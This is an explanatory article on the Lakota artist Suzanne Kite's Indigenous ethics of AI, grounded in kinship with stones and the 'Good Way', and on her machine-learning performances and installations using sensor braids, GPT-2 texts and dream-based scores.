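# Suzanne Kite's machine learning art: Íŋyaŋ Iyé, Wičhíŋčala Šakówiŋ and the body interfaces

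## Kite's ethics of AI: stones, kinship and the "Good Way"

Suzanne Kite (born 1990), who performs and exhibits as Kite, is an Oglála Lakota artist, composer and scholar. She grew up in Southern California, has family on the Pine Ridge Reservation in South Dakota and is an enrolled citizen of the Oglala Sioux Tribe. Montalvo Arts Center, where she held a residency in 2023, lists a BFA in composition from CalArts, an MFA from Bard College and a PhD in fine arts from Concordia University in Montreal. She is now an artist in residence and assistant professor at Bard, in New York State. According to CCS Bard's *Suzanne Kite*, she also directs the Wíhaŋble S'a Center for Indigenous AI there.

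Kite's performances and installations combine stones, dreams and sensors (most famously sensors in a long braid of synthetic hair) with machine learning, in which software derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. She has also developed an ethics for building such technology, much of it in conversation with her relatives.

An ontology is an account of what exists and what counts as a being. Lakota ontology counts stones, animals and spirits as beings, along with people. In the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which Lewis edited, a working group of mostly Indigenous scholars and artists describes protocol as guidelines for starting, keeping up and changing a relationship with a person, an animal, a rock or the wind.

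### What Kite's family teaches about stones

Kite (2023), in *Postmodernism Is Not Permission*, names the people who taught her: her maternal grandfather Maȟpíya Nážiŋ (in English Standing Cloud, or Bill Stover), her great-aunt Mary, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and her cousin Corey Stover. They taught her that some stones can communicate and hold memories of deep geological time. Kite means this literally. Her grandfather says that each of his stones has taught him something or is still teaching him. Her aunt says that a special stone spends its whole life looking for the person it is meant for.

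These relationships are most formal in the sweat lodge, a covered willow frame in which people pray and sing in the steam from heated stones. They address the stones as Grandmothers and Grandfathers. Kite writes that participants perceive a kind of intelligence in the stones throughout the ceremony, though she prefers the word "interiority". She takes the word from the anthropologist Philippe Descola, who uses it for what English speakers call mind, soul or consciousness, including the capacity to feel, intend and dream.

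In Lakota cosmology, interiority comes from Tákuškaŋškaŋ, a powerful entity that gives breath and spirit. Humans can see the spirits in other beings, draw them out and even bribe them, but they cannot make them. An engineer therefore could not bring a machine to life, as happens in science fiction, and a machine could not wake itself. Kite asks whether machines already contain spirits that something else put there, and she leaves the question open.

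### From stones to AI: "Making Kin with the Machines"

Kite first applied these ideas to AI in *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), an essay she wrote with three co-authors. It responds to "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto in which the technologist Joi Ito attacked the belief that computers can simulate and solve everything. The four agreed with much of the manifesto but objected that Ito still put human flourishing first. They wanted a "circle of relationships" that included AI systems, which people would treat with respect and not as tools or slaves. After a shared introduction, three of them wrote separate sections from different traditions, and all four said that they spoke only for themselves and not for any community.

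Kite's section bases its ethics of AI on the standing of stones. She argues that nobody can have a proper relationship with a nonhuman without first recognising it as a being, and that Lakota ontology already recognises stones as beings. Relationships bring duties, above all reciprocity. Her example is the huŋká ceremony for making human relatives, which obliges people to give presents and a feast, so anyone considering it should first ask whether they can afford to. Computers are made of mined minerals, so anyone who enters a relationship with AI also enters one with the stones inside it and with the mines and lands they came from. She concludes that, as things stand, "relations with AI are therefore relations with exploited resources", and that an ethical approach has to reconsider the standing of every component, back to the mine.

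Part of Kite's argument holds even for readers who do not accept that stones are beings. In Adjacent's *There Is No "Artificial" Intelligence* (2019), the writer Gabriella Garcia illustrates Kite's point with coltan, a metal ore used in electronics, whose mining has contributed to civil wars and human rights abuses. A reader who thinks that rocks are just rocks can still object to the harm done to miners. The Lakota premise adds an obligation to the ore itself, which good wages would not meet on their own.

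However, Kite's claim that *some* stones communicate doesn't establish that the refined silicon in a processor does. She offers interiority as one possible test of who can be a relation, but declines to argue about which entities pass because, in her view, Lakota ontology makes the question irrelevant. It begins from an interconnected whole in which nonhumans do not rank below humans. This is probably enough for someone who already accepts that ontology, but others will want a reason to start there, and the one she gives is mostly about consequences. Following the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., she argues that a worldview that permits the enslavement of any single thing ends up protecting nobody.

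Kite's co-authors take different approaches. The historian Noelani Arista bases her Hawaiian section on pono, a standard of balance and right conduct that measures quality of life by the health of land and people together. She writes AI as "ʻĀIna", a pun on ʻāina, the Hawaiian word for land, and argues that we should treat it as we treat whatever feeds us. In her view, today's AI fails the standard of pono because it works as a slave that increases its developers' power and wealth.

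In the Cree section, the performance artist Archer Pechawis is more worried and more candid about disagreement. Pechawis recalls a dinner in early 2018 at which mostly Native friends rejected the idea of accepting AIs as kin, some of them vehemently. One wrote afterwards that AI had already arrived as an exploitative, capitalist technology. The Cree language keeper Keith Goulet, by contrast, immediately considered which kinship terms one would use for an older or a younger AI, then accepted the idea with a proviso. Pechawis fears powerful systems that serve governments and corporations according to the same values that produced genocide. The proposed remedy is programming languages grounded in Cree thought, which Pechawis estimates could reach only a tiny fraction of the world's AI.

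Neither of these sections says much about minerals. The route through the mine is Kite's own.

Chronogram, a Hudson Valley magazine, reports that the essay is widely considered the founding text of Indigenous AI, but the working group in Lewis's volume lists it as one of several starting points, along with a 2017 paper that Angie Abdilla co-wrote on Indigenous robotics.

### "How to Build Anything Ethically"

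The four authors ended their essay unsure whether such ideas could scale into general guidelines. Kite attempted guidelines in "How to Build Anything Ethically", a chapter she wrote in discussion with her aunt, her cousin and the artist Scott Benesiinaabandan. It came out in January 2020 in Lewis's volume, which grew out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi.

Its central idea is the "Good Way", the Lakota expression for doing something by ethical protocol. Making decisions in the Good Way means looking seven generations ahead, and Kite takes this to mean seven generations of AI systems when the decisions are about AI. She concentrates on hardware because she argues that nobody can make AI ethically until its physical parts are ethical too.

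The first half of the chapter sets the building of a sweat lodge beside the building of a computer that will house an AI. There are eleven stages:

| Stage | Sweat lodge | Computing device |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticing | Tend the fire for someone else's lodge; wait for a vision before starting your own practice | Study with knowledge keepers in computation, ethics and mining |
| Need | Family or community needs purification, prayer or medicine | Ask why anyone needs the device |
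| Stakeholders | Stone spirits, plants, animals, humans, guardian spirits | Communities at the source, the raw materials themselves, the environment, transporters, builders, users |
| Raw materials | Willow, rocks, tobacco, cloth, buffalo hide, with something given for each | Transparent, regulated extraction; research into devices with no new materials |
| Constructing | Pray at each crossing of the poles | Lay out circuits for symbolic meaning as well as function; offer tobacco at each step |
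| Internal components | Fire Keepers build the fire that heats the stones | Arrange processor and memory with special care |
| Waking up | Singers wake the spirits of the rocks | The programmer starts the code |
| Algorithm | The songs: their language, order and melody | The software, from training sets to interfaces |
| Transformation | Water becomes steam, willow becomes ash | Current becomes information that humans can sense |
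| Announcement | Hold a feast in honour of the new object's spirit | Name the computer and announce it to its stakeholders |
| Death cycle | Reuse, burn or return everything to the earth | Design for repair, recycling and reuse |

Some rows are more practical than others. A manufacturer could act on the last one now, and campaigners for a legal right to repair already want that. But "Waking up" is an analogy between singing and running a program, and it is hard to see what an engineer would do differently after reading it.

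The comparison is most useful for raw materials. A lodge takes sixteen willows, and the builder offers tobacco for them, or a piece of their own hair if there is no tobacco. Collecting the water also calls for an offering. With the buffalo hide, the builder has to consider how the hunter killed and skinned the animal and whether its spirit was released in a Good Way. Each material has its own protocol, and each exchange marks a relationship that continues afterwards. Corey Stover adds that builders shouldn't take more than can be replaced in a reasonable time, and should look elsewhere before "decimating an entire family of willows".

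Kite then applies the same demand to the computer, asking what anyone offers the earth in return for its metals, or the people whose land the mine is on. Her answer for the humans begins with fair wages, and for the nonhumans it is the repair of the land to a healthy state. She also wants money for research into devices that use no newly extracted material and, eventually, nothing mined at all. Stover's rule seems to require that last aim, because ore, unlike willow, does not grow back on any timescale that matters to a builder. A strict reading of the rule therefore forbids mining however well the company pays.

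The second half of the chapter widens the view from one device to a whole AI system. Kite proposes eight "protocol streams" that flow together into an ethical AI. Her text spells out seven and leaves the complete set to an illustration by Kari Noe:

- how people collect the data
- how they build the device
- how they compensate the beings it uses or affects
- how they use the system
- how they design the software architecture
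- how they create the coding language
- how they govern and oversee the result

Within each stream the builder asks eleven questions, given here in paraphrase:

1. Consultation: who are the elders and knowledge keepers for this protocol?
2. Stakeholders: which humans and nonhumans, past, present and future, does it affect?
3. Raw material: what does the process require?
4. Compensation: what do the stakeholders or owners of the material receive, and what does that do to them?
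5. Construction: which methods are ethical?
6. Internal components: how should the builder prepare the parts?
7. Running the program: how can people carry out the protocol ethically?
8. Transforming: what changes into what?
9. Welcoming: how can the work finish in a way that is transparent to those it affects?
10. Life cycle: how can people go on using the result ethically?
11. Death cycle: how can it end ethically?

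Eight streams with eleven questions each make eighty-eight, and Kite expects the streams to branch further. She concedes that the process can be overwhelming.

The questions differ slightly from the table. Compensation is now a separate step, which strengthens the scheme. But the "need" stage is gone, so the list no longer covers whether anyone should build the thing at all. Six of the eleven questions begin with "how", and none covers what to do if the elders or the stakeholders refuse. The list works better as a guide for someone who has already decided to build than as a test that a project could fail.

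Kite bases the chapter on her family's teachings and does not speak for all Lakota. She asks readers to consider at what point they begin to respect things outside themselves, not to think of the computer as sacred. The tobacco and spirits listed in the table are part of building a computer "in a Lakota way", which she does not demand of everyone. She says that some of the proposals are impossible at present, some need investment in research, and some need a radical change in how technology companies run and whom they pay, but she doesn't say which are which.

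### What has changed since 2020

The framework has barely changed. The abstract for Kite's November 2023 talk of the same title, the University of Waterloo's *How to Build Anything Ethically* (2023), repeats the two examples and the caveats about feasibility almost word for word. CUNY's *What's the Art in Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of teaching materials that uses the recording, has students note down the same number of questions, eleven, along with ten considerations for making something in a good way. It also mentions that Kite's research project had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with another phrase, presumably "abundant intelligences", since her center at Bard belongs to a six-year program of that name that began in March 2023.

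Kite's statements about the present have become blunter. In 2021 she told Will Wilbur of New School News that making anything computationally is now "an inherent failure" because of the supply chain. In *Everything I Say Is True*, an annotated performance script for the Serpentine Galleries in London, she says that nobody has built an Indigenous AI yet.

She has also applied the rules to her own materials. In 2022 she exhibited a badly taxidermied deer, bought on eBay for $1,000, to show the horror of how people treat deer. A non-Indigenous artist in Tulsa then used the piece to justify an installation with three taxidermied birds, two of them long-eared owls. Kite took responsibility for this in her 2023 essay and resolved to think about getting her hides from Indigenous hunters. By March 2026 she had not fully made that change. The hide at her center's open house came from a neighbour who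 hunts with a bow, and she told Chronogram that she hoped to get the next one from hunters of the Stockbridge-Munsee Community, whose ancestral lands lie in the region.

The center's plans add detail to parts of the scheme that the 2020 chapter only named. Kite wants to store the brain and dream data the center collects on sovereign Indigenous land, under protocols that elders define, following work by Māori researchers. Three MBA students are trying to calculate the environmental impact of AI and data storage, which is proving difficult. In the same interview, Kite called reciprocity the most important Indigenous ethical value. She also complained that people criticise Indigenous communities for using new technology at all, then hold them to a higher ethical standard than anyone else when they do. She said that work towards an ethical computational system is "just at the beginning now."

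In March 2025, Rachel M. Tang reported in ArtReview's *Kite* that the artist does not regard AI as a collaborator and thinks of it as a vessel, an instrument or some other conduit. This seems to conflict with the idea of kinship and with the 2018 essay's shared plea not to treat AIs as mere tools. It fits Kite's own section of that essay much better, where spirits come from elsewhere and engineers cannot manufacture them. Being a conduit is not necessarily a low rank, since her grandfather describes himself in much the same way when he holds his stones and says that they "are going to speak through me".

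## 2013 to 2021: the sensor braid, Íŋyaŋ Iyé and the works with Devin Ronneberg

Nome Gallery dates Kite's first body interfaces to 2013 and her first work with machine learning to 2017. The interfaces are worn or handled devices whose sensors turn movement and touch into data. The gallery calls her "a first American Indian artist" to use machine learning in art, while Forge Project, in *Listener by Kite* (2023), calls her the first. Neither offers evidence, and the claims seem hard to check.

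It is unclear what Kite did with machine learning in 2017. That March she performed *Everything I Say Is True* for the Walter Phillips Gallery in Banff, Canada. A related sculpture had a sonar sensor, which measures distance by timing an echo. The annotated script she later published doesn't mention machine learning for either work. The first performance with a detailed account of its machine learning is *Listener*, from 2018.

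### *Listener* and the first braid

*Listener* premiered in Ottawa on 8 March 2018. Kite plays an Oglala woman who wanders alone in the future and picks up transmissions from a "Far Place" on listening devices passed down from woman to woman. According to the *Listener* page of SAW Video Media Art Centre, which presented the premiere, the main device is a braid. Forge Project notes that hair is sacred to the Lakota, and Kite asked, in part, how Lakota ideas about hair might change the design of technology.

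Zoë De Luca, who reviewed the premiere for C Mag, describes an accelerometer woven into synthetic hair. Its readings went to machine learning software, which controlled bell-like synthesizers, a bass drum and projections. One circular projection showed a spinning aerial view of Ottawa, and a larger one showed a white line moving over blue. A live feed from the local police scanner played in the room.

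Kite also made it very hard for herself to speak. In *Practising the Unattainable* (Bellow and Kite, 2021), an interview by the poet Riel Bellow, she explains that the system recorded her voice as she recited, then shuffled the recording every ten seconds. She could hear only the shuffled version, and trying to keep talking over it was overwhelming. She wanted this because it put her into a dissociative state of listening that she could not reach in ordinary life.

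Accounts of the technology in *Listener* differ. When the Kitchener-Waterloo Art Gallery streamed the work in June 2020, it described a braid that changes a synthesizer, whose sound goes to machine learning software that alters the video. The software in this account interprets sound, while De Luca describes it as interpreting movement. Both may be right, since Forge Project dates the work "2018–ongoing" and Kite could have rewired it.

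The name L-Sys, short for Lakota-Sys, is similarly ambiguous. De Luca uses it for the braid, while Kamloops Art Gallery's *Lakota-Sys (L-Sys), Listener* uses it for a video of shapes that guides the performance. The second meaning better fits the Kitchener account, in which Kite reads the shapes as they form and changes them by handling the braid, so she alters her score while she plays it.

### How the braid works

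Kite first built the hair-braid interface with James Hurwitz and later expanded it with the artist Devin Ronneberg, according to MIT List Visual Arts Center's *List Projects 31* (2025). The museum does not date the two stages or specify what each person contributed. Kite calls the result "something between instrument and sculpture".

The accelerometer in the 2018 braid measures acceleration along three axes. It also registers gravity, so its readings change when the braid tilts as well as when it swings or jerks. Later braids also respond to bending and touch. The sensors send a stream of numbers to a computer, and software turns them into settings for sound, light, video or the playback of text.

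A programmer could write that last step by hand, with rules such as "if the braid tilts this far, raise the pitch", but this gets tedious when several sensors control several qualities of sound at once. Wekinator, a free program that the computer scientist Rebecca Fiebrink released in 2009, lets an artist demonstrate the rule instead of coding it. According to ArtReview, Kite's braid uses Wekinator.

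The artist puts the braid in a position, chooses a sound for it, and records the two together as an example. After a few examples, she trains the program, which fits a function that also covers the sensor readings between them. She then switches the program to run, and the function maps each new reading to a sound as it arrives.

Here is an invented illustration. Suppose that a sensor reports how far the braid bends, from 0 for straight to 1 for folded double, and that the artist wants bending to control pitch. She records two examples, pairing a reading of 0.2 with 200 Hz and a reading of 0.8 with 500 Hz. If the program fits a straight line, it gets:

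pitch in Hz = 100 + 500 × bend

A reading of 0.5 then produces 350 Hz, although the program had no example at 0.5. Suppose she wants a shriek in the middle and adds a third example, 0.5 with 800 Hz. No straight line passes through all three points. The best-fitting line (by least squares) gives 500 Hz at 0.5 and misses every example. A small neural network, which Wekinator also offers, can fit a curve that comes close to all three. The artist plays with the result and adds or deletes examples until she likes it.

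Kite's own mapping is surely more complicated. Museums and reviewers describe its inputs and outputs, but not her training examples or the type of model.

It is also somewhat unclear when the learning happens. Rachel M. Tang writes in ArtReview that the software is "learning her movements" while Kite performs, and that the braid is "actively listening and learning too". *The Body is the Interface* (2024), PST ART's announcement for a later performance, says that each of her movements "trains" the software.

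This is probably loose wording. A training example needs both a movement and a sound, and somebody has to tell the program which sound goes with which movement. Kite could do that on stage, since training on a handful of examples takes seconds, but neither source describes her or an assistant doing so. PST ART describes the software as already "encoded with a Lakȟóta data set", which suggests training beforehand. She most likely trains the mapping before the performance and runs it unchanged.

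Kite adapts as she performs. De Luca describes a circular process in which Kite hears and sees the effects of her movement, then responds to them. To an audience, Kite and the model could easily seem to be learning from each other, even if the model stays the same throughout.

### Ronneberg and the braids that visitors handle

Ronneberg is a Los Angeles artist of Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian) and Okinawan descent. The biography in EFA Project Space's *Kite and Devin Ronneberg* lists a degree in music technology from CalArts, where Kite also studied, and a job designing and building experimental aircraft. The Vera List Center for Art and Politics credited him as "interactive installation and machine learning designer" for Kite's 2021 exhibition in New York. He is co-artist of the installations *Íŋyaŋ Iyé*, *Itówapi Čík'ala* and *Fever Dream*.

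Ronneberg and Kite describe AI somewhat differently. The biography in Everson Museum of Art's *Kite & Devin Ronneberg* mentions his "collaboration with artificial intelligence", while Kite, as the previous section noted, does not regard AI as a collaborator.

*Íŋyaŋ Iyé (Telling Rock)* dates from 2019, when the Bemis Center for Contemporary Arts in Omaha showed it in a group exhibition of sound art. The exhibition ran from 11 July to 14 September, according to e-flux's *Inner Ear Vision* (2019). Duran's Flash Art review, also titled *Inner Ear Vision* (2019), describes sound-processing and machine learning equipment interwoven with long braids of hair, wire and light. There were also pieces of fabric and hide embroidered with Native designs in conductive thread.

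Tang reports that visitors can handle several connected braids here, whereas only Kite handled the braid in *Listener*. The braids presumably control sound, and perhaps light, but neither reviewer explains what each gesture does.

The materials list begins with song, power and sound, followed by processors, "machine learning decisions" and handmade circuitry, then gold, silver, copper, aluminium, silicon and fibreglass. Most artists would write only "electronics". Kite had argued in 2018 that a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the minerals inside it. The list reflects that argument by naming the materials, although it does not include the mines the minerals came from.

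"Machine learning decisions" is the odd item in the caption. In the invented example above, a decision would be the 350 Hz, the number the model supplies for a reading outside its examples. Listing such numbers next to copper treats them as something the artists built with. Tang thinks that this listing, together with handling the braids, makes an abstract idea tangible. However, a visitor who bends a braid and hears a change can't tell whether a trained model or a hand-written rule produced it, so visitors depend largely on the caption to know that machine learning is involved.

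The list also leaves out the hair, the fabric and the hide, possibly because it describes only the computing. MIT List Visual Arts Center gives the same twelve items for the computer system in Kite's performance *Her hair was heavy*.

*Itówapi Čík'ala (Little Picture)* is a closely related work. Experimenta describes long brown braids hanging from a circular fixture in the gallery ceiling, with wires linking them and electrical pulses running through them. In *Itówapi Čík'ala (Little Picture) / Sensory Entanglements*, Kite and Ronneberg (2020) explain that the work speaks and listeners respond by bending and moving the braids, which affects the sounds. Neither description mentions the embroidered hides or a trained model that links the bending to the sound.

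The artists connect the piece to Lakota ontology, in which metals and rocks can have a will of their own. They hope that people who think of nonhumans as able to listen will engage with them through mutual respect and responsibility. The installation can suggest such respect and responsibility but does not seem to require them, since, judging by the descriptions, yanking a braid produces a sound just as handling it carefully does.

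### *Her hair was heavy*

Kite also kept performing with the braid herself. She first performed *Pȟehíŋ kiŋ líla akhíšoke. (Her hair was heavy.)* (2019) at the Intertribal Noise Symposium, a forum for Indigenous electronic music that the artist Nathan Young curates. She made several versions of the work before making an eight-minute video. The title is partly literal. She told ArtReview that the braid got heavy and "honestly kind of gross" as she swung it around and dragged it across the floor.

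GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, generated much of the text. It was trained on a huge body of writing to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. According to the MIT List Visual Arts Center, the braid's sensors control the playback of the text. The word "playback" suggests that Kite generated the text beforehand and that GPT-2 does not respond to her on stage.

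Other sounds, including growling synthesizers, a call to prayer and bursts of radio from India, China and Norway, sometimes drown out the words. Another machine learning algorithm uses the audio to manipulate the video behind her. Kite's body therefore affects the video only through the sound, much as in the Kitchener account of *Listener*.

Kite developed the movement with the choreographer Olivia Camfield. Some passages are frantic and others methodical. She bends backwards, twists, and opens her mouth wide as if to scream, but makes no sound. Meanwhile, the speaker of the GPT-2 text keeps asking, "Am I real? I should be real, right?" and accusing someone of lying. These lines are not good evidence that the machine doubts its own existence, because people have written many paranoid monologues, and a program that predicts text would produce lines like these whether or not it had any interior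 life.

The piece ends with a version of the Lord's Prayer addressed to uranium, in which the speakers ask it to "Give us this day our daily isotopes", to forgive the accidents and to deliver them from radiation. At the time, Kite was researching American conspiracy culture and the effects of nuclear weapons development on Indigenous people. She describes the work as turning away from healthy relationships with stones and towards violent rituals that worship material. People also pray in the presence of stones in her family's sweat lodge, but as part of a relationship with obligations on both sides, whereas the people praying to uranium want its power.

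Kite used the braid and AI-generated text again in *Take Care My Boy* (2021), which she made while mourning both her grandfathers. The video sets her movements with the braid beside footage of her cutting her own hair short, a Lakota mourning practice. It also includes a klezmer tune on the violin and her last recording of Maȟpíya Nážiŋ, the grandfather who taught her about stones. Both this piece and *Her hair was heavy* began without a written score and were transcribed afterwards.

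### *Fever Dream*

Kite and Ronneberg returned to the subject of conspiracy theories in *Fever Dream*, which has no braid. EFA Project Space in New York first showed it from 30 January to 6 March 2021. An old cathode-ray television stood on a plinth, and a lidar sensor measured how close visitors came. Burke explains in *Speculations on the Infrared* that lidar measures distance with pulses of invisible laser light.

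As visitors moved closer or further away, the television switched between channels of footage that the artists had scraped from the internet. According to EFA Project Space, the footage included UFO sightings, space cults, news broadcasts, and press briefings about "illegal aliens". One target of the work is the theory that "ancient aliens" built Indigenous earthworks and monuments, which denies that Indigenous people could have built them.

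GPT-2 generated the subtitles from a library of texts that the artists chose, which Burke describes as anticolonial literature. The library probably included other texts too, or else the model drew a good deal from its original training, because Te Tuhi's *Fever Dream, 2021 (transcript)* is full of the language of cults and alien contact. It contains references to the "Next Level" and the "Father's Kingdom", and at one point advice to speak in code.

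Six passages in the transcript open with "The proximity to evil can be measured by" and then diverge, one to cancers from mining and another to the price of human flesh. GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it, so the artists probably wrote this opening as a prompt and ran it repeatedly. The opening suits a work in which a sensor changes the channel when visitors approach the screen, as does the line "Come closer to the screen", which appears three times.

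*Fever Dream* involves visitors quite differently from the braid installations, where people choose to take hold of something. Te Tuhi, the New Zealand gallery, describes the work's sensor as "harvesting data from visitors" and turning them into unwitting actors in the system. "Harvesting" may be too strong, since none of the descriptions mentions storing data, but the piece still monitors visitors to a small degree as a way of criticising surveillance.

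Later versions vary. The Everson Museum of Art replaced the television with a large projection, Te Tuhi lists a custom-built screen, and EMAF's *Fever Dream* is a six-minute work dated 2022.

### *There lies the road*

In 2021 Kite also made her most direct attempt so far to apply the Good Way, the ethical protocol described in the previous section, to an artwork. She spent a year as a research fellow of the Vera List Center for Art and Politics working out how artists could make AI art ethically, with protocols based on Lakota ontologies. The project, *Wówasukiye waŋží ahóuŋpȟapi kte (There is a rule that we must observe)*, ended in *Hél čhaŋkú kiŋ ȟpáye (There lies the road)*, an exhibition at PS122 Gallery in New York from 3 to 12 December 2021, with a performance on the second evening.

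The main installation was *Napé okíčhiyuspa okáwiŋȟ wačhíuŋhíyayapi. (Holding hands we encircle each other in dance.)*. The checklist gives its materials as a synthetic hair braid, "three machine learning knots" and projectors. It does not explain the knots, which presumably held the sensors or electronics in the braid.

*Song of Curves*, Bellow and Kite's essay for the exhibition, describes three hundred feet of braided hair running through the space. Sensors in the braid picked up how visitors moved, and the system translated this into images of flowing, dripping rock. Bellow wrote from conversations with Kite and not from a visit, so this description is closer to a statement of what Kite intended than to a report of how the work behaved. The imagery is apt because rock does flow over geological time, though here a visitor's few minutes of movement set the pace.

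For the performance version, Kite draped and bent a braid that hung from the ceiling. Tang heard a solo viola, shimmering strings and synthesised thunder, and reports that AI transformed existing musical improvisations in real time. This matches a method Kite had described to Bellow earlier that year in connection with her 2020 album *People You Must Look at Me*. She records skilled improvisers separately over a backing track, arranges the recordings into a planned form, then uses the braid to play over or between them. In June 2022 the Ontario concert presenter NUMUS staged *There lies the road* with the braid, machine learning and musicians.

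The exhibition also displayed the method, in a set of wall diagrams called *Imákȟaheye (Method)* that Kite made with the designer Bobby Joe Smith III. Each shows the process of making something, "whether an artwork or an AI". One is a dome with earth and stars inside it and an act of creation floating in the centre. Its seven lines come from the sweat lodge, where they honour the four directions, the heavens, the earth and oneself. Another is the kapemni, a twisting vortex shaped like an hourglass, which connects the world of the stars to the world of the stones. For Kite it shows an idea arriving from the "Other World" like a lightning strike. The maker has to give thanks for the idea and hold a feast for the tools, always trying to give more than they receive. Points on the circular diagrams mark occasions for listening, exchange and gifts.

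She developed these diagrams in conversation with Lakota community members. John Duane Goes In Center told her about agates half a billion years old and why he reveres them. Her cousin Corey Stover made the half-hour video *Iron Road* with her and Becky Red Bow. In a shorter video, the musician Santee Witt shows the stones he prays with and the ceremonial drum he plays, which has magnetic stones around its rim. The Vera List Center held a public discussion in May 2021 with Scott Benesiinaabandan, Clementine Bordeaux and Jason Edward Lewis about making art in a Good Way.

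This is a serious response to the demand that builders consult knowledge keepers first. It is less clear how the conversations shaped the machine, because Kite's exhibition notes explain a maker's obligations but not how they changed her choice of sensors, software or suppliers.

Kite laid out *Wóolowaŋ wakáǧe. (I composed this music.)* in the same room as the diagrams and videos. Bellow describes the arrangement as a story in Lakota semiotics. It is a piece of music, and its label lists stones as the only material.

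## 2021 to 2026: dreams as scores, Wičhíŋčala Šakówiŋ and Dreamlike Star

Kite treats arrangements of stones as graphic scores, which notate music in shapes or images for performers to interpret. Since 2021 she has made many of her scores from dreams, including her own, other musicians' and eventually the public's.

### Why dreams count as knowledge

Quillwork is the art of decorating hide with dyed porcupine quills. Some Lakota quillwork designs tell stories, and some artists see the design in a dream or vision before they make it, according to Creative Capital's *Ohutkan / Wachacha Wiwihanble (Dreaming Roots / Blooms)*, which describes a work Kite is still developing. This gives Kite a precedent for getting designs from dreams. She calls this part of her practice "dreaming as knowledge-making" in Surface's *In Suzanne Kite’s Practice, the Cosmos Collide*.

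Gaining this knowledge is more like receiving a song than learning a fact. Kite asks many of her collaborators where new songs come from. The MIT List Visual Arts Center reports that for the Lakota musician Santee Witt, prayer is the protocol, he is the channel, and he receives a song in return. A dream arrives in much the same way, and the maker then has to handle it properly. In Elimelech's *The jittery quilt we dream in; welcome to Cosmologyscape*, Kite says that communities need ways to make new knowledge around their own values, whether they are making art or technology.

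A sceptic could reply that a sleeping brain only rearranges what it already holds. A composer could still use that material, so the objection does little to undermine composing from dreams. It matters more for the claim that humans and other beings often communicate in dreams, which the Albuquerque Journal's *Suzanne Kite’s 'Dreaming with AI' at MoCNA invites play and reflection* attributes to Lakota culture. As with the stones, Kite's case rests on what Lakota people teach and experience, which outsiders have no obvious way to check.

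In ArtReview, Rachel M. Tang describes dreams in more physical terms, as electrical pulses that have inputs and outputs, like AI systems, and are "not the product of unknowable forces". Her description is hard to reconcile with the MIT brochure, in which songs stand for the unknowable in the world and in people, and art pursues the unknowable.

### The shape kit

Kite writes dreams down with a "shape kit" that the Lakota graphic designer Sadie Red Wing set out in a 2016 master's thesis. It contains geometric symbols such as a feather, a house, lightning and a cloud. Lakota women traditionally used them in quillwork, while men drew more figurative pictures. The MIT brochure also credits two-spirit people, whose gender roles fall outside man and woman, with looking after this visual language. Its grammar consists of repeating a symbol, combining it with others and reflecting it.

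The dreamer picks symbols for what happened in the dream and arranges them. Kite or a collaborator then fixes the arrangement in stones, thread, print or animation, and performers decide how to play it.

Suppose someone dreams of a storm over their grandmother's house. They might put a house in the middle, a bolt of lightning on each side and a row of clouds above. One percussionist could play lightning as a crack on the snare drum and clouds as a soft roll, while another does the opposite. Their performances would follow the same order of events but might have no sounds in common. The players wouldn't know about the grandmother unless the dreamer told them, because the score doesn't show whose house it is.

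Third Coast Percussion, a Chicago quartet, commissioned *Wógligleya (Tȟuŋkášila Čečiyelo)* (2021). In workshops, Kite asked each player to represent one of their own dreams with the kit. She hired the designer Unna Regino to combine the four designs into a single score and Giorgi Janiashvili to animate it for projection during the performance.

The percussionists decide beforehand what each symbol means to them. They start with noise, move through the symbols to the centre of the design and hold a chord. Witt then performs a piece of his own. Afterwards the quartet goes through the score again and returns to noise. Witt's daughter Acacia and his girlfriend, Melia Anthony, also sing in the work.

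Witt's contribution began with the birds in a tree outside his house. He told Kite that when he sings this song, they chime in "like the Sun Dance whistles", which are used in a major Lakota ceremony. He also told her that there were things he could not talk about. Kite let the finished piece include knowledge that Witt chose not to explain, and she did not ask him to turn it into symbols.

The MIT brochure mentions no machine learning in *Wógligleya*. The dreamers chose the symbols, and a human designer put them together.

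### Three months of dreams, in thread and then in stone

For *Oíhaŋke Waníča (Infinity)* (2023), Kite used the shape kit to translate three months of her own dreams into designs. She sent the designs weekly to an electronic embroidery machine in the galleries of the Center for Art, Research and Alliances in New York. The machine stitched them onto a long roll of black fabric. Kite then used the roll as a score for performances with her aunt, the klezmer violinist Alicia Svigals, and with the Cherokee artist Robbie Wing and the duo LEYA.

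An embroidery machine follows a file of stitches and needs no machine learning. The Albuquerque Journal credits the New York center with translating the dreams, but it probably confused the translation with the embroidery, which was done there.

Kite has also embroidered deer hides by machine. *Mnišma wakignúŋke 1* (2023) measures 127 by 80 centimetres and includes glass beads and conductive thread. Nome Gallery calls these hides interactive and says some serve as tactile musical scores, but it does not explain what happens when someone touches one. Another 2023 work, *Iktómiwin (My Grandfather's Vision)*, exists both as stones on the floor and as a written score.

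For *Wičháȟpi Wóihaŋbleya (Dreamlike Star)* (2024), Kite rearranged the symbols from the same three months of dreams into a compact score. At MIT, the score appeared as found stones on a reflective floor, an animation on the wall behind them and a print. A soundtrack layered her poetry over an orchestral version of the score.

The video lasts about 21 minutes, and descriptions of it differ. MIT describes a purple night sky full of stars. Tang saw a pool of water with stones at the bottom and symbols scattered across it, as if her head were under the surface. They may be describing different parts of the video. In both accounts, the symbols appear on the wall and in the stones underfoot.

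Kite also performs among the stones. She and the choreographer Olivia Camfield gave each symbol in the kit a movement, so that Kite can follow the score symbol by symbol with her body. She wears sensors, and a long braid carries more. The sensor data shifts the pitch of the sound, distorts and delays it, and changes the video. Sean Hellfritsch programmed both the sound and the video.

When Kite reaches the centre of the score, she repeats her movements in reverse, and the poem also runs forward and then backward. In Surface, Kite says that this mirrored structure reflects the Lakota principle of reciprocity. But reciprocity in the sweat lodge means giving something to somebody else, and here the performer only repeats what she has already done.

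Machine learning most likely enters the work through the braid, as in Kite's earlier performances. Tang says Kite's body and braids here produce a "Lakȟóta dataset" for the software. The installation seems to need no machine learning when nobody is performing.

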